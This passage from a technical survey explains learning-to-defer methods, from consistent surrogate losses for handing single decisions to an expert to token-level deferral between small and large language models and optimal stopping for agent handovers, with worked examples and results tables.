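The first term is the usual log loss on the correct label. The second term raises the output for deferral, but only on examples where the expert was right. When the expert was wrong, the loss doesn't depend on which wrong answer the expert gave. The model's own target is always the true label, so unlike SFT on a takeover, this training does not teach the model to copy the expert.

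The proof of consistency takes a few lines. For a fixed $x$, the average of the loss over labels and expert answers is

$$-\sum_k\eta_k(x)\log p_k(x)-e(x)\log p_\perp(x).$$

This is a log loss with weights $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ and $e$, which add up to $1+e$. A log loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the weights, for the same reason that SFT reproduces an expert's frequencies. The optimum is therefore

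$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+e},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{e}{1+e}.$$

All the outputs share one denominator, so $p_\perp$ is the largest exactly when $e$ is at least as large as every $\eta_k$ (apart from ties). Deferring in those cases is the best rule when calls carry no penalty. If the engineer is right 90 percent of the time, two reports would come out as follows.

| True class probabilities | Output for checkout | Output for payment queue | Output for deferral | Decision |
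|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.368 | 0.158 | 0.474 | Defer |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.026 | 0.474 | Answer "checkout" |

The deferral output is the same in both rows because it depends only on the engineer. It is not the probability that deferring is the right decision, and at the optimum it never exceeds one half.

The training data must contain the true label and the expert's answer for every example, and these must come from separate sources. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the label and another radiologist's reading as the expert's answer. A log of takeovers lacks many of the engineer's answers and often has no independent record of who was right.

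Mozannar and Sontag tried to reduce this burden on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated an average person by sampling from the answers that about fifty people had given for each test image. The system had these answers for only 5,000 images, so a second model predicted where the person would err on the other 50,000. The system deferred on 48 percent of the images and reached 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 95.2 percent for the simulated person alone. A baseline that estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately and chose the higher one deferred on 21 percent and reached 95.1 percent. On a set of tweets with a simulated expert, the new loss and the baseline were about equally accurate.

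These scores date from 2020 and the networks are now old, but one result on the tweets is still a useful warning. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.23 between the two rates. The gap was 0.03 for a simulated expert that was equally accurate on both groups, but it rose to 0.45 when the confidence baseline combined the classifier and the expert. The system loss adds up errors regardless of who bears them, so a low total can hide such a gap.

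### Giving up accuracy where the expert is strong

The best rule assumes that the model can represent the true class probabilities everywhere. A small model may have to choose where to be accurate, and it should then give up the cases the expert handles well. Mozannar and Sontag added a weight $\alpha$ for this purpose:

$$-\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[m=y]+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big)\log p_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x)$$

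With $\alpha=1$, this is the original loss. With a smaller $\alpha$, examples the expert got right count for less in the model's own training, and at $\alpha=0$ the model learns to answer only from examples the expert got wrong.

They tested it on artificial data with two groups of points, where the expert used the best rule for one group and the model could draw only a single straight boundary between the labels. A model trained to fit both groups may fit neither. With $\alpha=0$, the system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the confidence baseline, and about as accurate as a model trained only on the group the expert did not know. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 1, the advantage disappeared.

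Setting $\alpha$ below 1 gives up the guarantee of consistency, which has been proved only for $\alpha = 1$, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. The second report in the table shows how a lower value can fail. If the engineer's errors are unrelated to which label is correct, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 multiplies the weights of both labels by $0.1+0.5\times0.9=0.55$. The outputs become 0.36, 0.02 and 0.62, so the system defers to the engineer, who errs on 10 percent of such reports, even though the model would err on only 5 percent. A low $\alpha$ also leaves the model least accurate on the reports the engineer handles best, which is a problem on nights when no engineer is available.

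### Unreliable estimates of the expert

A hospital may want to know how likely the doctor is to be right, and not just who should decide. The extra-class loss appears to supply this, since $p_\perp=e/(1+e)$ can be solved for $e$:

$$e=\frac{p_\perp}{1-p_\perp}$$

In the worked example this gives $0.474/0.526=0.9$, the correct value. But a trained network is not exactly at the optimum, and nothing keeps $p_\perp$ below one half. If the network outputs 0.6 for deferral, the estimated chance that the expert is right is 1.5. Verma and Nalisnick found impossible values like this for 39 percent of the test images in a CIFAR-10 simulation. After they capped those values at 1, the estimates still differed from the expert's actual accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average.

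They replaced the softmax with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no classifiers, an approach called *one-vs-all*. Let $g_k$ be the score for label $k$, $g_\perp$ the score for deferral and $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms. The loss is

$$\phi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k)+\begin{cases}\phi(g_\perp)&\text{if the expert was right}\\\phi(-g_\perp)&\text{if the expert was wrong.}\end{cases}$$

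Each classifier estimates a separate probability, and the last estimates only the probability that the expert will be right. For the first bug report, the ideal outputs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The loss is consistent, and the average error of the estimates fell to 3.0 points with no drop in accuracy. A drawback is that the label probabilities no longer have to sum to 1. In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) later traced the softmax method's fault to its loss, which treats deferral symmetrically with the labels, rather than to the softmax itself. Their asymmetric softmax loss also gives valid probabilities.

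### Underfitting from query costs and extra experts

A query cost causes a different problem. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss weights each option by the highest cost minus that option's own cost. When the engineer is wrong, deferring has the highest cost, $1+c$. A wrong label costs 1, so it receives a weight of $c$ when it should receive none. On average, this adds $c(1-e)$ to the weight of every label.

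This extra weight leaves the best decision unchanged, but with many labels it far outweighs the real class probabilities. Suppose there are 100 labels, the query cost is 0.1, the expert is right half the time and the top label has a probability of 0.8. Without the query cost, the ideal output for that label is 0.53. With it, the extra weight totals 5, against 1 for the real class probabilities, and the output falls to 0.13. A network with limited data then confuses the label with others more easily, which is a form of *underfitting*. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier fixes, fitting the deferral rule after the classifier and removing the superfluous term during training.

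Liu and colleagues found that adding experts has a similar effect even when calls are free. With several experts, the shared denominator becomes 1 plus the sum of their accuracies. If the shop has ten engineers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the outputs for the first report are 0.07 for checkout, 0.03 for the payment queue and 0.09 for each engineer. The gap between the two labels shrinks from 0.21 to 0.04. The researchers tested this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, by adding simulated experts who each knew five breeds of dog. Each new expert raised the best accuracy a system could reach, but the trained system's accuracy fell.

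Their remedy, PiCCE, looks at the experts who were right on an example and rewards only the one with the highest current score. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that this lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. An expert with a slight early lead keeps being rewarded, and a specialist in rare cases may stop being used. They instead train a softmax over the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, so that neither part affects the other's scale. For the first report, the ideal outputs are 0.7 and 0.3 for the labels and 0.9 for every engineer, however many there are. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, their method beat the extra-class loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

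Separate estimates should also make it easy to include a different fee for each expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines the cost of an expert as the loss from its answer plus a known fee. The gate could subtract each engineer's fee from their estimated accuracy and compare the results, and it would not need retraining when a fee changes.

### When the model cannot be ideal

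Consistency guarantees apply when training can reach any function, and they may mean little for a restricted class of models. Mozannar and colleagues constructed a case in which a linear classifier and a linear gate together make no errors, but all the earlier losses they tried failed to find a good pair. They also proved that even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear pair that does noticeably better than guessing, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which researchers believe they are not. They gave an exact method based on integer programming, but it can handle only problems of moderate size.

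For larger problems they proposed a loss that, up to a constant factor, is

$$-\log\big(p_y(x)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_\perp(x)\big).$$

Suppose the engineer is right about a report, and the system puts 0.99 on deferral and 0.005 on the correct label. The decision could hardly be better. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is nevertheless 5.3, nearly all of it because the model would not have given the answer itself. The new loss is 0.005, because it accepts either route to a correct result. It is *realizable-consistent*: if some model in the class makes no errors, minimising the loss finds one that makes none. (This holds for classes in which a model's scores can be multiplied by any constant, such as linear models.)

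Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is when calls are free. Their result covers a family of losses with both properties, which includes this one. They also proved that if the loss is within $t$ of its minimum, the system's error rate is within $\sqrt{2t}$ of the lowest possible. The bound is loose, since a gap of 0.005 in the loss still allows 10 percentage points of extra error.

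Their experiments on real datasets suggest that the choice of loss affects accuracy only slightly. The table gives averages over three runs. "Answered" is the share of cases on which the system did not defer.

| Loss | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: answered | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | 91.6% | 45% | 96.3% | 64% |
| One-vs-all | 92.2% | 59% | 96.3% | 68% |
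| Mozannar and colleagues | 91.8% | 55% | 96.6% | 67% |
| Mao, Mohri and Zhong, one variant | 92.2% | 58% | 96.8% | 77% |

On each dataset, the best and worst accuracies are only about 0.6 percentage points apart. The deferral rates differ more. On the tweets, Mozannar and Sontag's loss defers on 55 percent of cases and the variant in the last row on 42 percent, with similar accuracy. None of these losses included a query cost, so they did not penalize using the expert's time. A developer who pays for each call would probably care more about the deferral rates than about the accuracies.

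### Training only the gate

All the losses so far train the model and the gate together. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call this the single-stage setting and contrast it with a two-stage setting, in which the model is fixed and training adjusts only the gate. In the two-stage setting, the model is treated as one more expert with its own cost, and the gate must choose the expert with the lowest cost for each case.

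*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that learning when to defer becomes ordinary classification if there is one expert who is free to consult. The gate's choice makes no difference when the model and the expert are both right or both wrong, so it can learn only from cases where exactly one of them is right. Suppose that on 1,000 past bug reports the model and the engineer were both right on 640 and both wrong on 60, while only the engineer was right on 210 and only the model on 90. The model alone scores 73 percent and the engineer 85 percent. A perfect gate would score 94 percent, but there are only 300 useful examples to learn from. The more often the model and the engineer are both right or both wrong, the more past reports the gate needs.

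The gate must also predict whether the expert will succeed before deciding whether to call it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* considers learned gates that predict a second model's success from the first model's outputs. These gates can avoid the failures of a plain confidence threshold, but they behave much like one when the second model's success is hard to predict from those outputs.

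Two-stage training suits a large language model that the developer cannot retrain, and when the engineer changes, the developer only has to train a new gate. However, it gives up the benefit of $\alpha$ in the two-group experiment, where the model did well by specialising in what the expert did not know. That benefit is greatest for small models and small datasets. In Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 simulation with 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for separate models of the label and of the expert. A large pretrained model has less need to do worse on some kinds of cases in order to handle others, so two-stage training is probably the better method to try first.

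### Experts whose reliability drifts

The rule compares the model with $e(x)$, which depends on the case but not on the time of day. However, people's accuracy can change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. They replace $e(x)$ with $e_t(x)$, the expert's chance of being right about $x$ at step $t$ of a session. The rest of the rule stays the same, but the system may now defer on an X-ray at nine o'clock and read the same X-ray itself at noon.

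They estimated $e_t$ in two ways. One version has a separate deferral score for each step of the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and takes as input whether the expert's last known answer was correct. During training this input is available for every step, but in use it is available only for deferred cases. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system on CIFAR-10, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators over 50 steps.

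| Method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

When the annotators' actual answers were replayed, the recurrent network's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers per person. On chest X-rays, the average area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well scores separate sick from healthy patients, with 1 as perfect) rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The drift in the X-ray test came from a study of tired radiologists but was amplified to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of that gain is weak evidence of what a real hospital would see.

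Most of the improvement comes from knowing the time. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.4 points, because the simulated experts' accuracy followed the same curve over time in training and in testing. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from that curve, adding up to 0.6 points when accuracy dropped suddenly. Real fatigue may also affect hard cases more than easy ones, but the simulations don't model this difference.

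When the recurrent network estimates that the engineer is tired, it sends fewer reports, so it gets fewer answers that could show the engineer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check for recovery. Deferring may well produce a worse answer than the model would have given, and the system loss for a single decision has no term for what the gate learns from the engineer's answer.

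## Deferring for part of a generated text

A model trained with the losses for a single decision hands over either the whole answer or none of it, which wastes the expert's time when the answer is a text. In the action "open payment queue", for example, the small model predicts "open" and "queue" well and needs help only with "payment". Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to hand over single tokens or short spans instead. This is difficult mainly because ordinary training text has no labels showing which tokens a stronger model should have written.

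### A hidden writer for each token

*Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Co-LLM, a method that pairs a small *base model* with a larger or more specialised *assistant model*. It treats which model generates each token as a hidden variable. The base model is the policy and the assistant is the expert, and only the base model is trained.

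For token $w_t$, let $z_t$ be 0 if the base model writes it and 1 if the assistant does. The gate is a *head*, a small extra output on the base model. It takes the vector $u_t$ that the base model computes from the text so far and turns it into a deferral probability, using a single vector of weights $v$:

$$d_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v\cdot u_t}}$$

The joint probability of a text and a particular assignment of writers is

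$$P(w,z)=\prod_t P(z_t\mid w_{<t})\,P_{z_t}(w_t\mid w_{<t}),$$

where $P(z_t=1\mid w_{<t})=d_t$, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the base model and the assistant. The *marginal likelihood* sums this over every possible assignment. A text of 20 tokens has about a million assignments, but the gate reads only the text so far and not who wrote it, so the sum splits into one short sum per token:

$$P(w)=\prod_t\big[(1-d_t)\,p_B(w_t\mid w_{<t})+d_t\,p_A(w_t\mid w_{<t})\big]$$

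Here $p_B$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities that the base model and the assistant assign to the recorded token. Training minimises $-\log P(w)$ and adjusts the gate and the base model together. It needs one number from the assistant for each token, $p_A$, so the assistant cannot be a human expert. The same is true of the teacher in on-policy distillation.

### The log of a mixture

Madras and colleagues' loss for single decisions averages two log losses. Co-LLM averages two probabilities and then takes the logarithm. For one token, the two losses are

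$$\text{expected log loss}=-(1-d)\log p_B-d\log p_A,$$

$$\text{mixture loss}=-\log\big[(1-d)\,p_B+d\,p_A\big].$$

Suppose the base model gives "payment" a probability of 0.1, the assistant gives it 0.8, and the deferral probability $d$ is 0.5. The expected log loss is $0.5\times2.30+0.5\times0.22=1.26$. The mixture gives "payment" a probability of 0.45, so its loss is 0.80. The mixture loss is never larger than the expected loss, and the two are equal if $d$ is 0 or 1 or if both models give the token the same probability.

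The losses differ more in what they teach the base model. Ordinary SFT puts a weight of 1 on the base model's log probability. Differentiating the mixture loss gives the weight

$$\frac{(1-d)\,p_B}{(1-d)\,p_B+d\,p_A}=\frac{0.05}{0.45}\approx0.11.$$

The base model's token probability therefore gets 11 percent of the usual gradient weight. By Bayes' rule, this is also the probability that the base model wrote "payment", given that the text contains it. Under the expected log loss, the weight is $1-d$, or 50 percent, however good the assistant is. The table keeps $p_B$ at 0.1.

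| Assistant's probability | Deferral probability | Weight on base model, mixture | Weight on base model, expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 11% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 91% | 50% |

The base model thus learns less of what the assistant predicts well and more of what it gets wrong. The effect reinforces itself because the same example also raises the deferral probability. Once that probability reaches 0.9, the base model has almost stopped learning "payment". As with Mozannar and Sontag's low $\alpha$, this works well only while the expert is available.

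The two losses also lead to different gates when several tokens can follow the same history. The expected log loss is linear in $d$, so the best deferral probability is 0 or 1. The mixture loss can be lowest at an intermediate value, when the assistant predicts some of those tokens better and the base model predicts others better. The gate then outputs a mixing proportion, which the system still has to turn into a decision about whether to defer.

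### Starting labels, thresholds and results

Shen and colleagues found that the models began to collaborate sooner when the gate was first trained on rough labels. A token gets the label "defer" if it is the assistant's most probable next token but not the base model's. They first fitted only $v$ to these labels, then discarded the labels and trained everything on the marginal likelihood.

During generation, the system calls the assistant whenever $d_t$ exceeds a threshold. Mixing the two distributions would match the training more closely but would require running both models for every token. The researchers chose a threshold for each pair of models and each dataset, using only 20 to 60 held-out questions. The chosen values ran from 0.05 to 0.80, and the share of deferred tokens from about 10 to 90 percent, so a threshold that works for one task is a poor guide to the right threshold for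 another.

The table shows their results with Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model rates an answer above an older model's answer.

| System | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 | 69.3 |
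| 7B from Co-LLM, assistant blocked | 33.0 | 6.4 | 32.2 | 70.6 |
| 7B and 70B, fixed labels | 40.0 | 12.3 | 33.7 | 56.7 |
| 7B and 70B, Co-LLM | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 | 71.9 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 52.5 | 11.7 | 35.5 | 78.6 |

The scores are now outdated, since *PyroDash* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 78 percent on GSM8K for a model with 4 billion parameters before further training. The pattern is still interesting, because the 70B assistant in Co-LLM had no fine-tuning and scored only 13.5 on GSM8K by itself. The base model supplied the form of the answer and the assistant filled in the difficult parts. When asked for $a^3\cdot a^2$ with $a=5$, a fine-tuned 7B model answered 125. When a mathematics model wrote about 40 percent of the tokens, the pair reached the correct answer, 3125. The mathematics model alone produced nothing useful.

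The "fixed labels" row shows whether the hidden variable improves results. In this version, the rough labels stay fixed as the gate's targets, and the base model trains on all tokens as usual. Co-LLM scores higher on all four datasets, but on GSM8K and BioASQ the threshold search chose 1.00 for the fixed-label system, so it never deferred. Its GSM8K score of 40.0 is therefore that of the 7B model alone, yet it is 5.5 points above the same model with ordinary fine-tuning. With 200 test questions, one standard error is about 3.5 points, so much of that difference may be noise. Co-LLM's 15-point lead on AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, is much better evidence for training with the marginal likelihood.

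Blocking the assistant shows how much the base model failed to learn. Without the assistant, the base model scores slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on three datasets and slightly above it on the fourth, and the 1.5-point difference on GSM8K is three questions. So the loss of skill that the gradient predicts is small here, perhaps because the gate deferred on few tokens in most of these tasks.

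A wrong token from the assistant can also spoil the text that follows. In one recipe, a mistake led to an endless list of chopped herbs. In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), the router adds its own scores for the next token to those of the expert it selects, so it can correct an unreliable expert.

### A gate for a fixed model

*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) studies the two-stage setting, in which only the gate learns, and extends the theory of consistent losses from single decisions to sequences. It distinguishes two kinds of partial deferral based on what the expert can do.

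An expert that can write one token at a time allows *token-level deferral*. Let $l_t$ be the loss from keeping the small model's token and $c_t$ the cost of using the expert's, which can include the expert's errors. The gate produces a score $r_t$ and defers if it is zero or more. One suitable surrogate loss is

$$l_t\log(1+e^{-r_t})+c_t\log(1+e^{r_t}).$$

Averaged over cases with the same history, it is lowest at $r_t=\log(\bar l_t/\bar c_t)$, where the bars denote averages. If the small model's next word is wrong 60 percent of the time and the expert's 20 percent, the best score is $\log3$, or about 1.1, so the gate defers.

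Other experts can only finish what the model began. For example, a route-planning program may take about as long to add one city to a tour as to complete it. *One-time deferral* therefore picks one point from which the expert produces the rest of the output. Each permitted point has a total penalty, which combines the small model's errors before that point with the expert's price and errors after it. Training uses a log loss that weights each point by the highest total penalty minus that point's own, as in Mozannar and Sontag's general loss. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for handing over at the start, 0.3 for handing over halfway and 0.7 for never handing over. The weights are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0, so the gate's ideal outputs are one third, two thirds and zero, and it chooses halfway.

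Rayan and Tewari tested both kinds on short news summaries, with a small and a larger version of the language model T5. They also tested one-time deferral on tours of 50 cities, in which a neural network started the tour and an optimisation program finished it. For each gate, they plotted the system's loss against the number of deferred tokens and measured the area under the curve. The table shows how much smaller that area was than with random deferral.

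| Gate | Summaries | Tours |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output, best of seven gates | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| One-time, model's confidence | −1.5% | −4.4% |
| One-time, trained gate | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Token-level, model's confidence | 5.5% | not tested |
| Token-level, trained gate | 7.6% | not tested |

An ideal gate would have reached 15.5 percent on the summaries, so the trained token-level gate got about halfway. Most of that gain comes from deferring token by token, since a plain confidence threshold already reaches 5.5 percent. The one-time result on summaries varied by 4 points between runs, so it is too uncertain to show an advantage over deferring whole outputs. The measure counts only deferred tokens and leaves out the overhead of switching between models.

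Allowing more hand-over points did not always help. On the summaries, a gate that could hand over at four points improved on random deferral by 2.5 percent, while one that could hand over at any of the 21 points improved on it by only 1.2 percent. Rayan and Tewari compare the points to separate experts, and the result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that extra experts can make a deferral system harder to train.

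Covariate shift affects gates too. When Rayan and Tewari trained the token-level gate on histories built from the correct earlier decisions, it improved on random deferral by 6.5 percent. Training on histories built from its own decisions raised this improvement to 7.7 percent. The gap is only about one standard deviation, but it is in the expected direction. Co-LLM's gate trains entirely on recorded text, so it never trains on the mixed texts that the two models produce together.

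### Which tokens change the outcome

Co-LLM's starting labels treat all differences between the models alike, even one as small as "let us" versus "let's". Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) built labels in *R2R* that ignore such harmless differences. They took answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and checked, at every position, which token a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have written. Where the two differed, the large model continued both versions to the end of the sentence, and another model judged whether the meaning had changed. Of 7.6 million tokens, 10.8 percent differed, but only 4.9 percent changed the reasoning. The latter share was 2.8 percent in mathematics and 9.7 percent in question answering.

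A separate router then learned to predict these labels from the small model's outputs. On competition mathematics problems, the small model's accuracy rose 4.6-fold when the large model wrote 12.9 percent of the tokens. Only 2.8 percent of mathematics tokens were labelled as needing the large model, so the router appears to make many calls that the labels would not require.

Labelling this way also assumes that the small model would continue from a corrected token much as the large model does. The large model completes both versions of the sentence to produce the labels, but in use the small model has to continue from the corrected token. *FutureBridge* (2026) reports that tokens preferred by a large model may not support the small model's later reasoning. On five mathematics benchmarks, choosing tokens by how well the small model could continue from them worked better than following the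 large model's preference.

A hand-over can instead be judged by the final result. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu et al., 2025) used SFT to train a small language model to choose which of three models should write the next 50 tokens. The three were versions of one model from successive stages of its training. To produce each training label, the researchers had each version write the next segment, sampled 32 continuations of each segment, and scored the finished texts. The label was the version with the best average score. This required 96 continuations per label. Randomly chosen models wrote them, so the label shows which choice is best if all later choices are random. Even so, the method gave the best results on 13 of 18 datasets.

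### Hand-over tokens

A head or a router must run alongside the base model as an extra part. It is simpler to add a hand-over token to the base model's vocabulary and have the model defer by writing it. SFT can then train deferral with the ordinary log loss, but someone has to decide where the token goes in the training texts.

In *RelayLLM*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sampled texts from the small model itself and inserted, at random places, a command requesting a certain number of tokens from a larger model, from one to several thousand. After the command, the training text continues with the small model's own words. SFT on these texts teaches the small model how to format a request, but not when help is useful.

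The model learns when to ask for help through reinforcement learning with GRPO. If any attempt at a problem succeeds without help, unaided correct answers receive a reward of 1.5, and aided correct answers receive 1 minus the share of tokens the larger model wrote. If only aided attempts succeed, every unaided attempt receives a penalty of 1. If all attempts fail, those that asked for help receive a small reward. Removing this last reward lowered average accuracy from 49.5 to 47.6 percent, probably because the model then asked for help too rarely.

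The small model had 1.7 billion parameters and the larger one 8 billion. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the small model scored 42.5 percent before training and 44.1 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. When it could defer to the larger model, it scored 49.5 percent, with the larger model writing only 1.1 percent of the tokens. *CITER* (2025), which trains a separate router by reinforcement learning, scored 46.8 percent.

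Huang and colleagues then blocked all requests for help. On the four easier benchmarks, accuracy fell from 66.8 to 60.3 percent, slightly above the 59.5 percent scored by the model that had never had help. On the two hardest, it fell from 15.0 to 11.9 percent, below that model's 13.2 percent. The trained model seems to have come to rely on being able to ask. Losing the expert's knowledge may not explain the whole drop, since even a helper weaker than the small model gave better results than no helper.

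Lyu and colleagues choose the labels more carefully in their method, PyroDash. They ran the small model on each problem and compared its answer with the known one. If the answer was right, they put no hand-over token in the training text, but if it was wrong, a large model wrote a short correct solution and they inserted one to four hand-over tokens into it. The labels therefore indicate which problems need help, but Lyu and colleagues do not claim that the tokens mark the best places to ask for it.

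In these texts, the token follows correct reasoning by the large model, whereas in real use it would follow the small model's own, possibly failing, attempt. The texts then continue with the rest of the solution, which the small model never has to write when it hands over. That part still has an effect, because SFT trains the small model on whole solutions by a stronger model. After SFT, the small model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.4 to 46.3 percent without any calls to the large model.

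Reinforcement learning again adjusts when the system defers, but the reward now includes a penalty for cost. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus $\lambda$ times the cost of the attempt as a fraction of the cost of running the large model alone. A call that costs as much as running the large model alone is therefore worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than $\lambda$, or 60 percentage points at $\lambda=0.6$. The large model takes over at most once and finishes the answer, which avoids paying repeatedly to send it the same text.

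| System | Average accuracy | Calls per 100 problems | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after SFT, alone | 46.3% | 0 | $1.32 |
| PyroDash, $\lambda=0.6$ | 54.6% | 1.2 | $1.78 |
| PyroDash, $\lambda=0.1$ | 55.3% | 5.8 | $4.71 |
| PyroDash, $\lambda=0.05$ | 64.0% | 97.5 | $39.29 |
| Large model alone | 57.7% | 100 | $49.36 |

At $\lambda=0.6$ the system hardly ever calls the large model, so most of the gain over SFT probably comes from the small model improving at mathematics. Halving $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the calls go from rare to almost constant, which suggests that $\lambda$ gives only coarse control over how often the system defers. The large model scores 41 percent on the AIME 2025 competition, which is low for 2026, so the test conditions may have reduced its score and made it easier to beat.

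Any such hand-over assumes that the expert can continue from text it did not write. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested this on 15 open-weight models by inserting misleading or helpful reasoning from another model into their work, and found that training for high benchmark scores does not ensure this ability. The expert can disregard a bad start to a mathematics problem, but an agent may have already changed the live payment system before it hands over.

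## Deciding when to hand over in a task of many steps

Suppose the agent that repairs the online shop can also run scripts on the live payment records. On turn 5 it runs a script that should delete duplicate charges but deletes genuine payments. An engineer who takes over on turn 13 can still fix the code but may be unable to restore the records. The engineer would have helped most by taking over just before turn 5, when the agent may have been no less confident than on other turns.

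A gate that judges each decision separately can easily miss this. Piatrashyn and colleagues built their household agent with irreversible actions in mind, but its gate measures only the small model's uncertainty about the next action. Lin and colleagues point out that good confidence estimates for single steps do not by themselves give a good estimate for the whole run. Suppose an agent is right on 90 percent of its turns and states 90 percent confidence each time, which is perfectly calibrated. About 35 percent of its ten-turn runs contain no error if the errors are independent, but 90 percent contain none if all the errors fall in the same tenth of the runs. When Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence was not consistently a better guide than the step number alone.

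Lin and colleagues argue that a gate should instead estimate the *intervention advantage*, meaning how much a different action now would change the outcome. A run that will fail no matter who takes over has a high risk of failure but no intervention advantage.

### Handing over now or one turn later

Choosing the moment to hand over is a problem of *optimal stopping*. On each turn the agent either continues or stops and gives the rest of the task to the expert. Let $q(h_t)$ be the expert's chance of success from history $h_t$, and let $c$ be the query cost. The value of the better choice is

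$$V_t(h_t)=\max\big\{\,q(h_t)-c,\;\;\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\mid h_t]\,\big\}.$$

The first term is the value of deferring now, and the second is the value of acting now, which includes the option of deferring later. On the last turn, the value of acting is the agent's own chance of success, so the calculation starts there and works backwards.

Suppose two turns remain. On the first, the agent acts correctly with probability 0.7, and a test then reveals whether it did. If the agent continues alone, it finishes the repair with probability 0.9 after a correct action and 0.1 after a mistake. The engineer finishes it with probability 0.95 if called at the start or after a correct action, and each call carries a penalty of 0.15. The best time to call depends on how likely the engineer is to finish the repair after a mistake.

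| | Mistake can be undone | Mistake is mostly permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's chance of success after a mistake | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Value of deferring now | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Value of acting now, with the option to defer later | 0.87 | 0.675 |
| Value of acting and never deferring | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In the second column, for example, acting now is worth $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times(0.30-0.15)=0.675$. The agent should therefore defer immediately if mistakes are permanent and wait if they are not. The two choices are worth the same when the engineer can rescue about 72 percent of mistakes. A gate based only on the agent's 70 percent confidence makes the same choice in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

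A *myopic* rule compares the value of deferring now (0.80) with that of never deferring (0.66), so it hands over in both cases. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* criticizes this rule for ignoring what another step might reveal. Before the test, the agent's estimate of the probability that it is on the right track is 0.7. Afterwards the estimate is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, so its average is still 0.7. Waiting still helps because the test shows which runs need the engineer. Without the test, acting first would be worth no more than 0.80, even if the engineer could undo any mistake.

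In that paper's formula, the stronger model has the same chance of success, $q$, whenever it takes over. Delaying the handover therefore provides information for a small penalty per token and does no damage. That assumption is reasonable when a model is only writing text, but for an agent that can delete payment records, $q$ has to depend on what the agent has already done.

The cost of a run also has to include what happens after the handover, because damage can appear later. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses a *switched policy*, which follows the learner up to a chosen step and the expert from then on. The paper compares the cost of the whole run with the expert's.

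### Deferring early with a model of the dynamics

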